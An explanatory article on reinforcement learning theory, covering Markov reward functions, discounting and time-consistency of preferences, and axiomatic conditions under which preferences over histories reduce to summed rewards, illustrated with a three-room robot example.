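# Reward functions over states as a description of what an agent wants, and where they fail

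## What are states, rewards and returns?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to achieve a goal by acting and observing the results. The agent may be a program, a robot, or an animal that a researcher models this way. Its goal usually takes the form of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or to each step from one situation to the next. The agent's task is to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. Engineers use reward functions to train machines, and theorists use them to describe what an agent wants. This format is compact, but the agent's preferences about the future can't depend on how it reached its present situation unless the description of that situation includes that information.

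### The Markov decision process

The formal model is the Markov decision process, which reinforcement learning took from optimal control. Its states, S, are the situations that the model distinguishes, and its actions, A, are the choices open to the agent in each state. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number as the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The whole process is written as the list (S, A, p, R, γ).

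Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate these processes with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The model has two states, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Searching with a high battery leaves it high with some probability and otherwise reduces it to low. Each can earns a reward of 1, and if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The modeller chose to leave the robot's position and the number of cans already in its bin out of the state, and Sutton and Barto call such decisions "more art than science". A state is therefore a particular model's description of one moment, and two modellers may give the same robot different states.

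In an even smaller process, a robot moves between a kitchen, a hall and an office, which lie in a row with the hall in the middle. It must change room at every step, so it has a choice only in the hall. The state is only the room the robot is in, not what it carries or where it was before. Moves never fail, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. If the goal is to be in the office as often as possible, the natural reward is 1 for every step that ends in the office and 0 for every other step.

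| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | go to hall | hall | 0 |
| hall | go to kitchen | kitchen | 0 |
| hall | go to office | office | 1 |
| office | go to hall | hall | 0 |

### The Markov property

The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the states. Given the current state and action, nothing earlier makes a difference to the chances of what comes next:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

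Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a requirement on how the state is defined, rather than a claim that the world has no memory. The state must include every aspect of the past that matters for the future. Students at McGill University (2026) similarly learn that the route to a situation is irrelevant, and that anything worth remembering counts as part of the situation. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the condition loses no generality in principle, because a modeller can always enlarge the state until it holds the entire past. In the three-room example, the current room is enough, because a robot that leaves the hall for the office arrives in the office regardless of where it was before the hall.

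Sutton and Barto apply the condition to rewards as well as to next states. A state can contain enough information to predict the next state but not enough to determine the reward that somebody has in mind. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where it can be hard to tell from a single moment or step whether a player has sheared a sheep to obtain wool. MineDojo, a Minecraft simulator for training agents, therefore uses a reward model that scores the last several frames of video together.

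Most of the literature stays with rewards that need no such look backwards. Authors write them as R(s), R(s, a) or R(s, a, s′), according to whether the number depends on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the next state too. The choice between the last two hardly matters for an agent that maximises an expected sum, since averaging over next states turns one into the other:

R(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)

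The term "reward on states", or "Markov reward", covers all three forms but excludes any reward that depends on anything before the current step.

### Trajectories, policies and returns

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. A history is the part of a trajectory that has happened so far, hₜ = (s₀, a₀, …, sₜ). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In general, a policy can depend on the whole history and is written π(a | h). A memoryless policy depends only on the current state and is written π(a | s). Sutton and Barto define policies as memoryless, while *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) allows them to depend on the history. For the three-room robot, a memoryless policy can be described by a single number, the probability of turning towards the office when in the hall.

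The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards possibly discounted. If rₜ₊₁ stands for R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the reward for the step that begins at time t, the return from time t onwards is

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

A task that always ends, such as a game of chess, can use γ = 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards. The three-room robot never stops walking, so a plain sum can't distinguish a robot that reaches the office every second step from one that reaches it every hundredth step, because both totals are infinite. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum is finite. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at each step, so γ = 0.9 means it lasts about ten steps on average. Endless tasks can also be evaluated without discounting, by using the average reward per step.

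Let the robot start in the hall with γ = 0.9 and turn towards the office every time. Its trajectory runs hall, office, hall, office, and its rewards run 1, 0, 1, 0. The return is

G₀ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 0 + 0.6561 × 1 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The first three visits to the office supply 2.47 of that total, nearly half.

The discount factor, γ, is part of the goal. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, an agent chooses between two loops of two steps each. The left loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. The agent does better on the left if γ is below 0.5 and on the right if γ is above 0.5, and the loops tie at exactly 0.5. The rewards are the same in every case, so they don't determine which loop the agent prefers without a discount factor.

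### Value and the Bellman equation

A return belongs to one trajectory. When chance enters, through the policy or through the transitions, what counts is the expected return, and the name for it is value. The value of state s under policy π is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

Computing this directly would mean averaging over endless trajectories. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces that calculation with a relation between neighbouring states. It rests on the fact that a return is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The value of a state under a memoryless policy is therefore the reward the agent expects on the next step plus γ times the value it expects of the state where it lands:

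V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)]

For the robot that always turns towards the office, the equation gives V(hall) = 1 + 0.9 × V(office) and V(office) = 0.9 × V(hall). Solving these gives 5.26 for the hall, as before, and 4.74 for the office. Suppose the robot instead tosses a fair coin in the hall to choose between the office and the kitchen. Both rooms lead straight back to the hall, so each is worth 0.9 × V(hall), and V(hall) = 0.5 + 0.81 × V(hall). The hall is then worth 2.63, half its earlier value.

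For the best achievable value, V∗, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′)]

In the hall, turning towards the office is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26, and turning towards the kitchen is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26. The robot should choose the office, and it should do so on every visit to the hall, because nothing on the right-hand side of the equation refers to an earlier step. This holds well beyond the example. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, recall the classical result that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is memoryless and leaves nothing to chance. (In infinite processes the result needs some technical conditions; in finite ones it holds as it stands.)

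The size of a reward means little on its own. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every state. At γ = 0.9, an extra 1 per step raises the value of all three rooms by 10 and doesn't change how policies rank. But in a task that can end, a large enough bonus per step gives the agent a higher return for delaying the end.

### Signal and description

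People use reward functions for two purposes, and writers often switch between them without saying so. The first is to signal to a learner what its designer wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, in numbers. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the method to the learner. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may learn to capture them and still lose the game.

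An observer can also use reward to describe what an agent's behaviour aims at. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a squirrel's behaviour may be understood as maximising a cumulative reward such as satiation. The reward function here is a theory about the squirrel, which may be wrong, rather than a numerical signal sent by a designer.

Another of Sutton and Barto's exercises shows that a reward function can fail as a learning signal and still describe what an agent wants. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any faster. The reward is a poor signal because the designer wanted a quick escape and every escape earns the same return. It still accurately describes an agent that cares about getting out and is indifferent to when. Asking whether a reward function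 captures what an agent wants treats it as a description, which is a separate matter from how well a learner responds to it as a signal.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues trace to 2004. He claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...".

In this wording, "scalar" means one number per step, so an agent that cares about both speed and safety must have a rate of exchange between them. "Cumulative sum" means that the worth of a trajectory is added up step by step. "Expected value" means that the agent ranks gambles only by their average return, and not by their worst case, for example. "Received" implies that the number reaches the agent from its observations or from an outside observer. "Well thought of" is the loosest phrase. Bowling and colleagues make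 it precise by requiring that the reward rank policies exactly as the goal does, and they prove that a reward on states can do this only for preferences that satisfy five axioms.

Sutton has been less categorical when teaching. In slides that accompany their textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal, and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible". For example, researchers have taught robots to walk with a reward proportional to forward motion, and a reward of −1 per step is enough to specify the goal of escaping a maze quickly. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan regard the reward hypothesis as a way to organise thinking about goals, much as economists once used the expected utility hypothesis. It is still a standard part of the curriculum, and Abel and Herrmann (2025) present it in Sutton's words in *Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture at Edinburgh.

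The goal of being in the office as often as possible easily fits the hypothesis, as the table of rewards shows. A different goal for the same robot, in the same three rooms, is to bring coffee from the kitchen to the office repeatedly. The robot picks up a cup whenever it enters the kitchen and puts it down when it reaches the office. Neither takes a separate step, so the states and actions stay the same.

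## In what sense does a reward on states make preferences independent of time?

The coffee robot's goal makes the value of each visit to the office depend on an earlier visit to the kitchen. The goal of being in the office as often as possible doesn't depend on earlier visits, so an observer can score it one step at a time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo draws a similar contrast between preferences over states and preferences over trajectories in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

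Ngo asks whether capable agents must have consistent preferences. The standard axioms of rational choice cover a single decision among mutually exclusive outcomes. An agent that acts over time makes many decisions, so he has to define what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are states, one occurs at every step, and the agent's preferences over them don't depend on the past. If outcomes are trajectories, only one ever occurs, and what the agent wants next may depend on the past in any way.

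Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. As preferences over states these choices are intransitive, since the traveller pays to swap each city for the next and ends up back at the start, $150 poorer. As preferences over trajectories they may be consistent, because the traveller may simply like going round in a circle. (Ngo's complaint about trajectories is that some preference over them fits any behaviour at all.)

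Ngo later heavily edited the forum version of the essay, which places both kinds of preference in a Markov decision process. In an edit note on the blog version, he writes that he is no longer confident that its two definitions are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

The traveller's case depends on the form of the reward. Suppose that the traveller gets a fixed reward for each day in a city, pays a fare for each ride, and may always stay put. Once in whichever of the three cities has the highest daily reward, or in one tied for it, the traveller does best to stay, because moving on costs a fare and no other city has a higher reward. Endless circling is therefore never the best plan under this kind of reward. But a Markov reward may also depend on the step from one state to the next. If each ride gives $60 worth of pleasure for a $50 fare, and the cities are otherwise alike, circling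 beats staying by $10 a day. The traveller then needs to know only the current city to choose the right train. Circling is thus evidence against a reward that depends on the city alone, but not against Markov rewards in general.

An agent that maximises expected return has preferences over whole trajectories even when its reward is defined on states, because the return depends on the whole trajectory. These preferences are of a restricted kind. "Independent of time" could mean that they don't depend on the past, that they don't depend on the order of events, or that they don't depend on the date. Each of these claims holds under different conditions.

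### The past

Consider an agent that has reached step t and is deciding how to go on. Its return from the start splits into two parts:

G₀ = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ) + γᵗGₜ

The bracket contains the rewards the agent has already received. The agent can no longer change them, so they add the same constant to the return of every continuation. The factor γᵗ is positive and also the same for every continuation. Ranking continuations by expected G₀ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by expected Gₜ.

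When the can-collecting robot's battery runs out, the penalty of −3 permanently lowers its total reward. But its best course of action from then on is the same as that of a robot in the same state whose battery never ran out.

The essay *Utility versus Reward function* compares an agent that maximises future reward with one that maximises a utility defined on complete histories of the world. It proves that the two agents make the same choices in tasks of a known, finite length because, given the history so far, their objectives differ by a constant that depends only on that history.

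In economics, Strotz (1955) drew the same split in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which studies a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. He wrote the person's utility as a total over the whole period, including the past, and remarked that the part up to the present is "historically given". His formula allows for someone who enjoys memories of past consumption, but that enjoyment only adds a constant. He noted an exception when utility at one moment depends on consumption at a later moment, as when someone looks forward to a holiday. The terms for past dates are then not yet settled and may still affect the choice.

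The constant cancels for any sum of rewards, even if future rewards depend on the past. For preferences to be independent of the past, the future part Gₜ must not depend on it either. The Markov property, applied to rewards as well as states, ensures this. An agent in the hall has the same possible continuations, with the same expected returns, whichever route it took there.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) treats this condition in a general setting, where every history has its own ranking of the plans that could follow it. Preferences depend only on the current state when any two histories that end in the same state have the same ranking. Haskell points out that this can fail even when the physical state is Markov, for instance because a person's wealth or habits have changed what they want. Ngo mentions someone who wins a million dollars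 and then cares less about further prizes. A sum of prize money can't represent that change, because the next prize adds the same amount to the total whether or not the person has already won the million.

These points also explain why a finite discounted problem always has an optimal memoryless policy. Let V∗(s) be the least upper bound on the expected return from state s over all policies, including those that use the agent's entire history. The argument has not yet shown that any policy reaches this bound. An agent that arrives in s later has the same bound, whatever its history, because it can copy any plan open to an agent that starts there. V∗ therefore satisfies the Bellman equation, which takes a maximum over actions. With finitely many actions, at least one attains that maximum in each state. Choosing one such action for every state gives a memoryless policy π.

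It remains to show that an agent that follows π for ever earns V∗(s) in expectation. Applying the equation n times shows that V∗(s) equals the expected discounted reward from n steps of π, plus γⁿ times the expected V∗ of the state where those steps end. If no reward is larger than M in absolute value, no V∗ is larger than M / (1 − γ) in absolute value, so the second term is at most γⁿM / (1 − γ) in size. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. For the office-seeking robot, with γ = 0.9 and M = 1, it is about 0.05 after 50 steps and 0.0003 after 100. The expected discounted reward from following π for ever is therefore V∗(s).

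The theorem doesn't rule out the use of memory. When two actions tie, an agent can choose between them based on its history without losing reward. An agent that can't observe its state directly also has good reason to remember past observations, because they are evidence about its current state. In the blog version of his essay, Ngo makes an exception for this case, saying that an agent with preferences over states may still consult past events for information about its present or future state.

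### The order of events

In a task that ends, γ can equal 1, and the return becomes a tally. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s and R(s) is the reward per visit, then

G = Σₛ N(s) R(s)

This formula doesn't include the order of the visits. Suppose one robot walks hall, office, hall, kitchen, hall, and another walks hall, kitchen, hall, office, hall. Both enter the office once, so both earn 1. At γ = 0.9, the first robot still earns 1, but the second earns 0.81 because it enters the office two steps later.

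If the reward depends on the step from one state to the next, the tally counts steps instead of visits. Ngo's traveller could go round the three cities in either direction and spend the same time in each. A reward on cities alone gives both tours the same return. A reward on steps can favour one direction, because the two tours have no step in common, but it still captures nothing about the order of the steps except that each must begin where the last one ended.

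Economics has a related assumption, the absence of intertemporal complementarity, which means that consumption in one period doesn't change the worth of consumption in another. Tjalling Koopmans lists it among his postulates in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Discounting is compatible with this assumption. It gives a later visit to the office less weight, but the weight depends only on when the visit happens, not on which rooms the robot entered before.

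When chance is involved, the tally gives way to an expected tally. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with each occasion discounted for its delay:

d^π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

The expected return J(π) then has a simple form. Write the expected reward at each step as a sum over states and actions, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

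J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π) R(s, a) = Σₛ,ₐ d^π(s, a) R(s, a)

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, with the rewards as fixed coefficients, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under every reward function on those states and actions.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the three-room robot starts in the hall, where it turns towards the office with probability q on every visit.

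| State and action | Discounted expected visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| hall, go to office | 5.26q | 1 |
| hall, go to kitchen | 5.26(1 − q) | 0 |
| office, go to hall | 4.74q | 0 |
| kitchen, go to hall | 4.74(1 − q) | 0 |

The visits add up to 1 / (1 − γ) = 10 for any q. The expected return is 5.26q, so a fair coin (q = 0.5) gives 2.63, which matches the earlier result from the Bellman equation.

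Compare the robot that tosses a fair coin on every visit to the hall with one that tosses a coin only once, at the start, and always goes to the same side. The second robot's expected visits are the average of those for q = 1 and q = 0, which is exactly the expected visits for q = ½. No reward on these states and actions can therefore rank one robot above the other, although the first divides its time between office and kitchen and the second never visits one of the rooms. An owner who wants every run to be balanced, and not just the average over runs, can't express that with such a reward.

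A robot that tosses every time, and so needs no memory, can replace the robot that tosses once and must remember the result. The same replacement is possible in any finite discounted problem. The memoryless policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b), where d is the occupancy measure of the original policy and b runs over all the actions. In a state that the agent never visits, any choice will do. The discounted visits to each state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted flow into it, which for the hall gives 5.26 = 1 + 0.9 × 4.74. Once the action probabilities in each state are fixed, these balance equations have only one solution, so the memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure as the original.

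The expected return is linear in q here because both side rooms lead straight back to the hall. In a larger process, it need not be linear in the action probabilities, because changing an early choice also changes how often the agent comes to make the later ones.

### The date

With a discount factor γ below 1, the agent gives less weight to later rewards, but its preferences don't change as time passes. Koopmans made the relevant property, stationarity, one of his postulates. If two endless programmes of consumption are identical in their first period, stationarity means that removing that period from both and bringing everything else forward by one period doesn't change which programme ranks higher. A discounted sum has this property because a shared first reward r gives returns of r + γG and r + γG′, which rank in the same order as G and G′, the returns from the remaining periods. Preferences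 are still independent of the date if the discount factor depends on the state and on nothing else.

Koopmans was interested in impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* concludes that calling impatience a mere preference doesn't explain why everybody shows it to some degree, when tastes in toothpaste, for example, vary immensely. Koopmans proved that stationarity and his other postulates, among them continuity and the existence of a best and a worst programme, imply impatience for broad classes of programmes. With summed rewards, for example, an endless run of good periods has an infinite total at γ = 1, so no finite number can represent the best programme.

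Stationarity concerns a ranking that someone holds at a single moment, so it doesn't guarantee that they will keep to today's plan tomorrow. For the plan to hold, they must also apply the same rule tomorrow, with delays measured from tomorrow. Someone who discounts hyperbolically may apply the same rule every day and still abandon the plan, because the rule isn't stationary.

In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, the present worth of a reward is value / (1 + delay). For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that arrives one step later.

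| Steps until the 10 | 10, hyperbolic | 15, hyperbolic | 10, γ = 0.9 | 15, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 5.90 | 7.97 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 12.15 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 13.50 |

Five steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15. One step ahead it is indifferent, and when the 10 is within reach it takes the 10. With exponential discounting the reversal can't happen. If the 10 is d steps away, the ratio of the two worths is

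10γᵈ / 15γᵈ⁺¹ = 2 / (3γ)

and d has cancelled. An agent with γ above 2/3 prefers the 15 at every distance, and one with γ below 2/3 prefers the 10 at every distance. The hyperbolic ratio is 2(d + 2) / (3(d + 1)), which falls as d grows and passes through 1 at d = 1.

*General non-linear Bellman equations* (2019) notes that studies of humans and animals have found preference reversals that exponential discounting can't predict. The rewards of 10 and 15 here are ordinary rewards on states and don't depend on the agent's history. The reversal comes entirely from the discounting.

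Strotz argued in 1955 that a person who is free to reconsider will generally not carry out the plan that looks best today, even if everything turns out as expected. In his model, the weight λ on a future moment depends on its distance from the present. A person who divides a fixed stock in the best way equalises the weighted marginal utility of consumption across all dates, so marginal utility must rise at the same proportional rate as the weight falls. As time passes, every remaining date gets closer, and the rate at its new distance may be different. The plan stays optimal only if the weight falls at the same proportional rate at every distance, which means discounting must be exponential, with λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

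He also described what people with other discount functions might do. Those who don't notice the problem keep abandoning their plans and become spendthrifts, while those who notice it may bind themselves in advance, even if they must give something up to do so. Five steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent in the table would give up as much as 0.48 in present worth, the gap between 2.14 and 1.67, to make sure of getting the 15. If it cannot bind itself, it can choose the best plan that it will actually carry out, and expect to take the 10.

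An agent can change its mind in this way without caring about the past, as the hyperbolic agent does when it departs from its plan. Haskell, by contrast, studies agents that may want different things after different histories but obey an axiom of dynamic consistency. If such an agent will prefer one continuation to another whatever state comes next, it already prefers a plan with the first continuation to one with the second.

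### Deadlines and clocks

Preferences can also depend on the date without causing any change of plan. Strotz imagined looking forward to champagne on 26 September. The weight he gives it may depend partly on how near the day is and partly on its being his birthday. The birthday adds the same weight whether he is planning in January or in August, so it gives him no reason to revise the plan.

A fixed deadline has a similar effect. The robot is back in the hall, but it now earns 1 for entering the office from the hall and 3 for entering the hall from the kitchen. With five steps left and no discounting, the best trip is kitchen, hall, kitchen, hall, office, for a total of 7. The right action in the hall therefore depends on how many steps are left. With five or three left, the robot should go to the kitchen, because it has time to come back and earn the 3, but with one left it should go to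 the office. A memoryless policy that chooses the kitchen with probability p earns 3 + 3p on average, so it can earn at most 6.

Adding a clock to the state solves this problem. Instead of "hall", the states become "hall with five steps left", "hall with three steps left" and so on, and each move reduces the count by one. The best policy on these larger states is memoryless again, and the rewards are still Markov rewards. However, there are more states, since three rooms and six possible counts make up to 18. The clock adds very little history to the state, because it records how long the agent has been going but not what happened.

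An agent with a limited horizon doesn't always need to track time. Murphy reads γ as the probability that the process survives each step. The process is then bound to end, but the expected time left is the same however long it has already run. The agent can't tell when the end is approaching, so it has no reason to act differently then.

A planning horizon that moves with the agent can make its preferences change over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) includes a discount function called bounded planning, which gives full weight to rewards up to n steps away and none to later ones. Suppose n is 5, with a reward of 10 five steps away and a reward of 15 six steps away. At first only the 10 counts, so the agent plans to take it. One step later both rewards are within range, and the agent prefers the 15. With a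 fixed deadline at step 5, the 15 would have stayed out of reach and the agent would have kept its plan.

A clock also explains a puzzle about hyperbolic discounting. One widely adopted justification, which Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, recount, is that a reward runs a constant risk of becoming unavailable, but the person doesn't know how large the risk is. Suppose that the reward survives each step with probability γ and that every value of γ between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The chance that it survives t steps is then the average of γᵗ:

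∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve. (*General non-linear Bellman equations* reports that a mixture of several exponential discounts closely approximates hyperbolic discounting, and this integral is the limiting case of such a mixture.)

Yet an agent who reasons in this way won't reverse its preference, because surviving is evidence that the risk is low. After s steps without a loss, the chance of surviving until step t is (1 + s) / (1 + t). Five steps in, when the 10 is available at once, the 15 is worth 15 × 6/7 = 12.86, so the agent waits, as it planned to. If an agent at the start can choose between 10 at once and 15 a step later, it values the 15 at 7.5 and takes the 10. The agent's choice therefore depends on the date, but its plans don't change. The reversals in the table come from an agent that restarts the curve at every step, as if it had learned nothing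 from surviving.

### Learning with other discount functions

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) classifies these cases by two properties. Let D(s, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time s to a reward at time t. Discounting is time-homogeneous if the weight depends only on the delay t − s. It is multiplicative if the weights for consecutive intervals multiply, so that D(s, t) = D(s, u) D(u, t) for any time u between s and t. Under mild conditions, only exponential discounting has both properties.

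| Discounting | Time-homogeneous | Multiplicative | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| exponential | yes | yes | plans hold, and no clock is necessary |
| unknown risk, with learning from survival | no | yes | plans hold, but actions may depend on the date |
| hyperbolic, measured afresh at each step | yes | no | plans may reverse |
| hyperbolic, with impatience that varies over time | no | no | plans may reverse, and actions may depend on the date |

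When the weights multiply, so that D(0, t) = D(0, s) D(s, t), the ranking at time s is the same as the original ranking, because every worth is divided by the same number, D(0, s). A modeller can therefore add a clock to the state, attach the reward D(0, t) R to each dated state, and use a plain sum. When the weights don't multiply, this construction preserves only the preferences the agent had at the start, so it describes an agent committed to its original plan rather than one that reconsiders.

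Schultheis and colleagues extended reinforcement learning to such cases, developing a theory for agents that have a model of their environment and act in continuous time. They examined when a hyperbolic objective is well defined, which is not guaranteed because the sum of the weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. They also gave a method for estimating a discount function from observed decisions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares ordinary values with values for which discounting begins at a later step. With exponential discounting, the two are proportional and so rank policies identically. This fails for other discount functions, and the analysis has to allow policies that change with time.

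Ko and Huh's method avoids the Bellman equation. Their program first trains a rough policy in a simulator. At each decision, it then simulates many futures, with the discount weights measured from that moment, and calculates how a small change in the present state would alter the return. It uses the average of these sensitivities to choose an action. When preferences are inconsistent, the method seeks an equilibrium rather than an optimal policy. In an equilibrium, the agent gains nothing by deviating briefly from its policy, given how it will act later. This is similar to Strotz's person who expects to disobey his own plans and plans with that in mind.

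They tested the method on problems with known reference solutions, usually with five dimensions. When discounting came from an unknown risk, the method's total error relative to the reference policy was between 0.015 and 0.030. The rough policy alone had errors of 0.038 to 0.062, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had errors of 0.22 to 0.25. In a hyperbolic consumption and investment problem, the method's mean error in consumption was 0.0035, compared with 0.064 for the best competing method. When impatience varied over time, the method's errors stayed below 0.008, while PPO's ranged from 0.24 to 0.29.

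The comparison with PPO is uneven because PPO learns without a model of the environment, whereas Ko and Huh's method needs a differentiable simulator or learned model. The results show that a program with such a model can compute good policies for these discount functions. They are much weaker evidence about agents that must learn from experience alone.

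## When is having preferences over histories equivalent to maximising summed rewards?

A reward function and a discount factor determine a return, and the return ranks everything an agent might do. Decision theorists start with the ranking and look for conditions under which numbers can represent it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found such conditions in the 1940s for choices under risk. Since 2019, reinforcement learning researchers have extended their result to agents that act over many steps, where the numbers have to be sums of rewards.

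### Four axioms for lotteries over histories

In the version by Bowling and colleagues, the outcomes are finite histories, which are sequences of transitions. Each transition pairs an observation with the action the agent takes in response, such as "in the hall, go to the office". The letter t stands for a transition, not a time. The empty history, ε, contains no transitions.

A lottery assigns probabilities to histories, and pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Lotteries matter partly because agents face chance, and partly because a ranking of guaranteed outcomes contains too little information. For example, ranking x above y and y above z doesn't determine whether an agent prefers y to a fair coin toss between x and z.

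A ≿ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C.

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both |
| Transitivity | if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1 |
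| Continuity | if A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Completeness allows an agent to be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but it rules out having no view on how the two compare. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends independence by imagining that a coin decides whether the agent gets C or its choice of A and B, and that the coin has landed but nobody has looked. If it came up for C, the agent's choice makes no difference. Otherwise, the agent gets whichever of A and B it chose, so it should choose the one it prefers.

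Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them. A ≿ B then means u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes:

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p u(A) + (1 − p) u(B)

We can find u for a few histories by giving the best one a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each of the others and some lottery between the best and the worst. If that lottery has a 70% chance of the best, the history has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so a + bu represents the same preferences for any number a and any positive b. u is unique apart from these rescaled versions.

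### A reward that may see the whole history

Bowling and colleagues turn any such u into rewards by treating each change in utility as a reward. If the agent has the history h and then makes the transition t, its reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h·t is h with t added at the end. For a history of three transitions, the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(t₁t₂)] = u(t₁t₂t₃) − u(ε)

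The intermediate terms cancel, so the plain sum differs from the utility only by a constant. An agent that maximises the expected sum therefore acts exactly on its preferences. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis is trivially true of every agent that obeys the four axioms.

But this is not generally a reward on states. For example, let u count the cups of coffee the robot has brought from the kitchen to the office. Going from the hall to the office adds 1 to u if the robot has just come from the kitchen and 0 if it has just come from the office, so no single reward for that transition can be correct in both cases.

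The four axioms don't connect the utility of one history with the utility of another. The three-room robot has 1,024 possible 20-step histories starting from the hall, and the axioms allow them to have any utilities. A reward on states has four numbers, one for each transition in the process. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the history-based reward, because doing so generally requires a complete record of the past.

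### Two conditions on the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reason that if the current state is enough to predict the future, it should also be enough to compare possible futures. They add an axiom called memorylessness. Let τ be any trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over trajectories that start from s. Then

τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M

where τ·L means that τ happens first and L follows. The condition resembles Koopmans's stationarity, but it applies to trajectories, in which each transition must begin where the last one ended.

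To see what memorylessness implies, fix a transition t that leads to state s′. The agent can rank lotteries from s′ by u(L), or it can rank the same lotteries with t in front, by u(t·L). Memorylessness makes the two rankings identical. Two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only by a constant and a positive factor, so

u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t) u(L), with m(t) > 0

Each transition thus has a reward r(t) and a multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. If every multiplier equals the same γ below 1, this is the ordinary discounted return. Memorylessness doesn't make the multipliers equal or keep them below 1. It still guarantees an optimal memoryless policy if every policy has a well-defined value, because a positive multiplier never changes which continuation is best.

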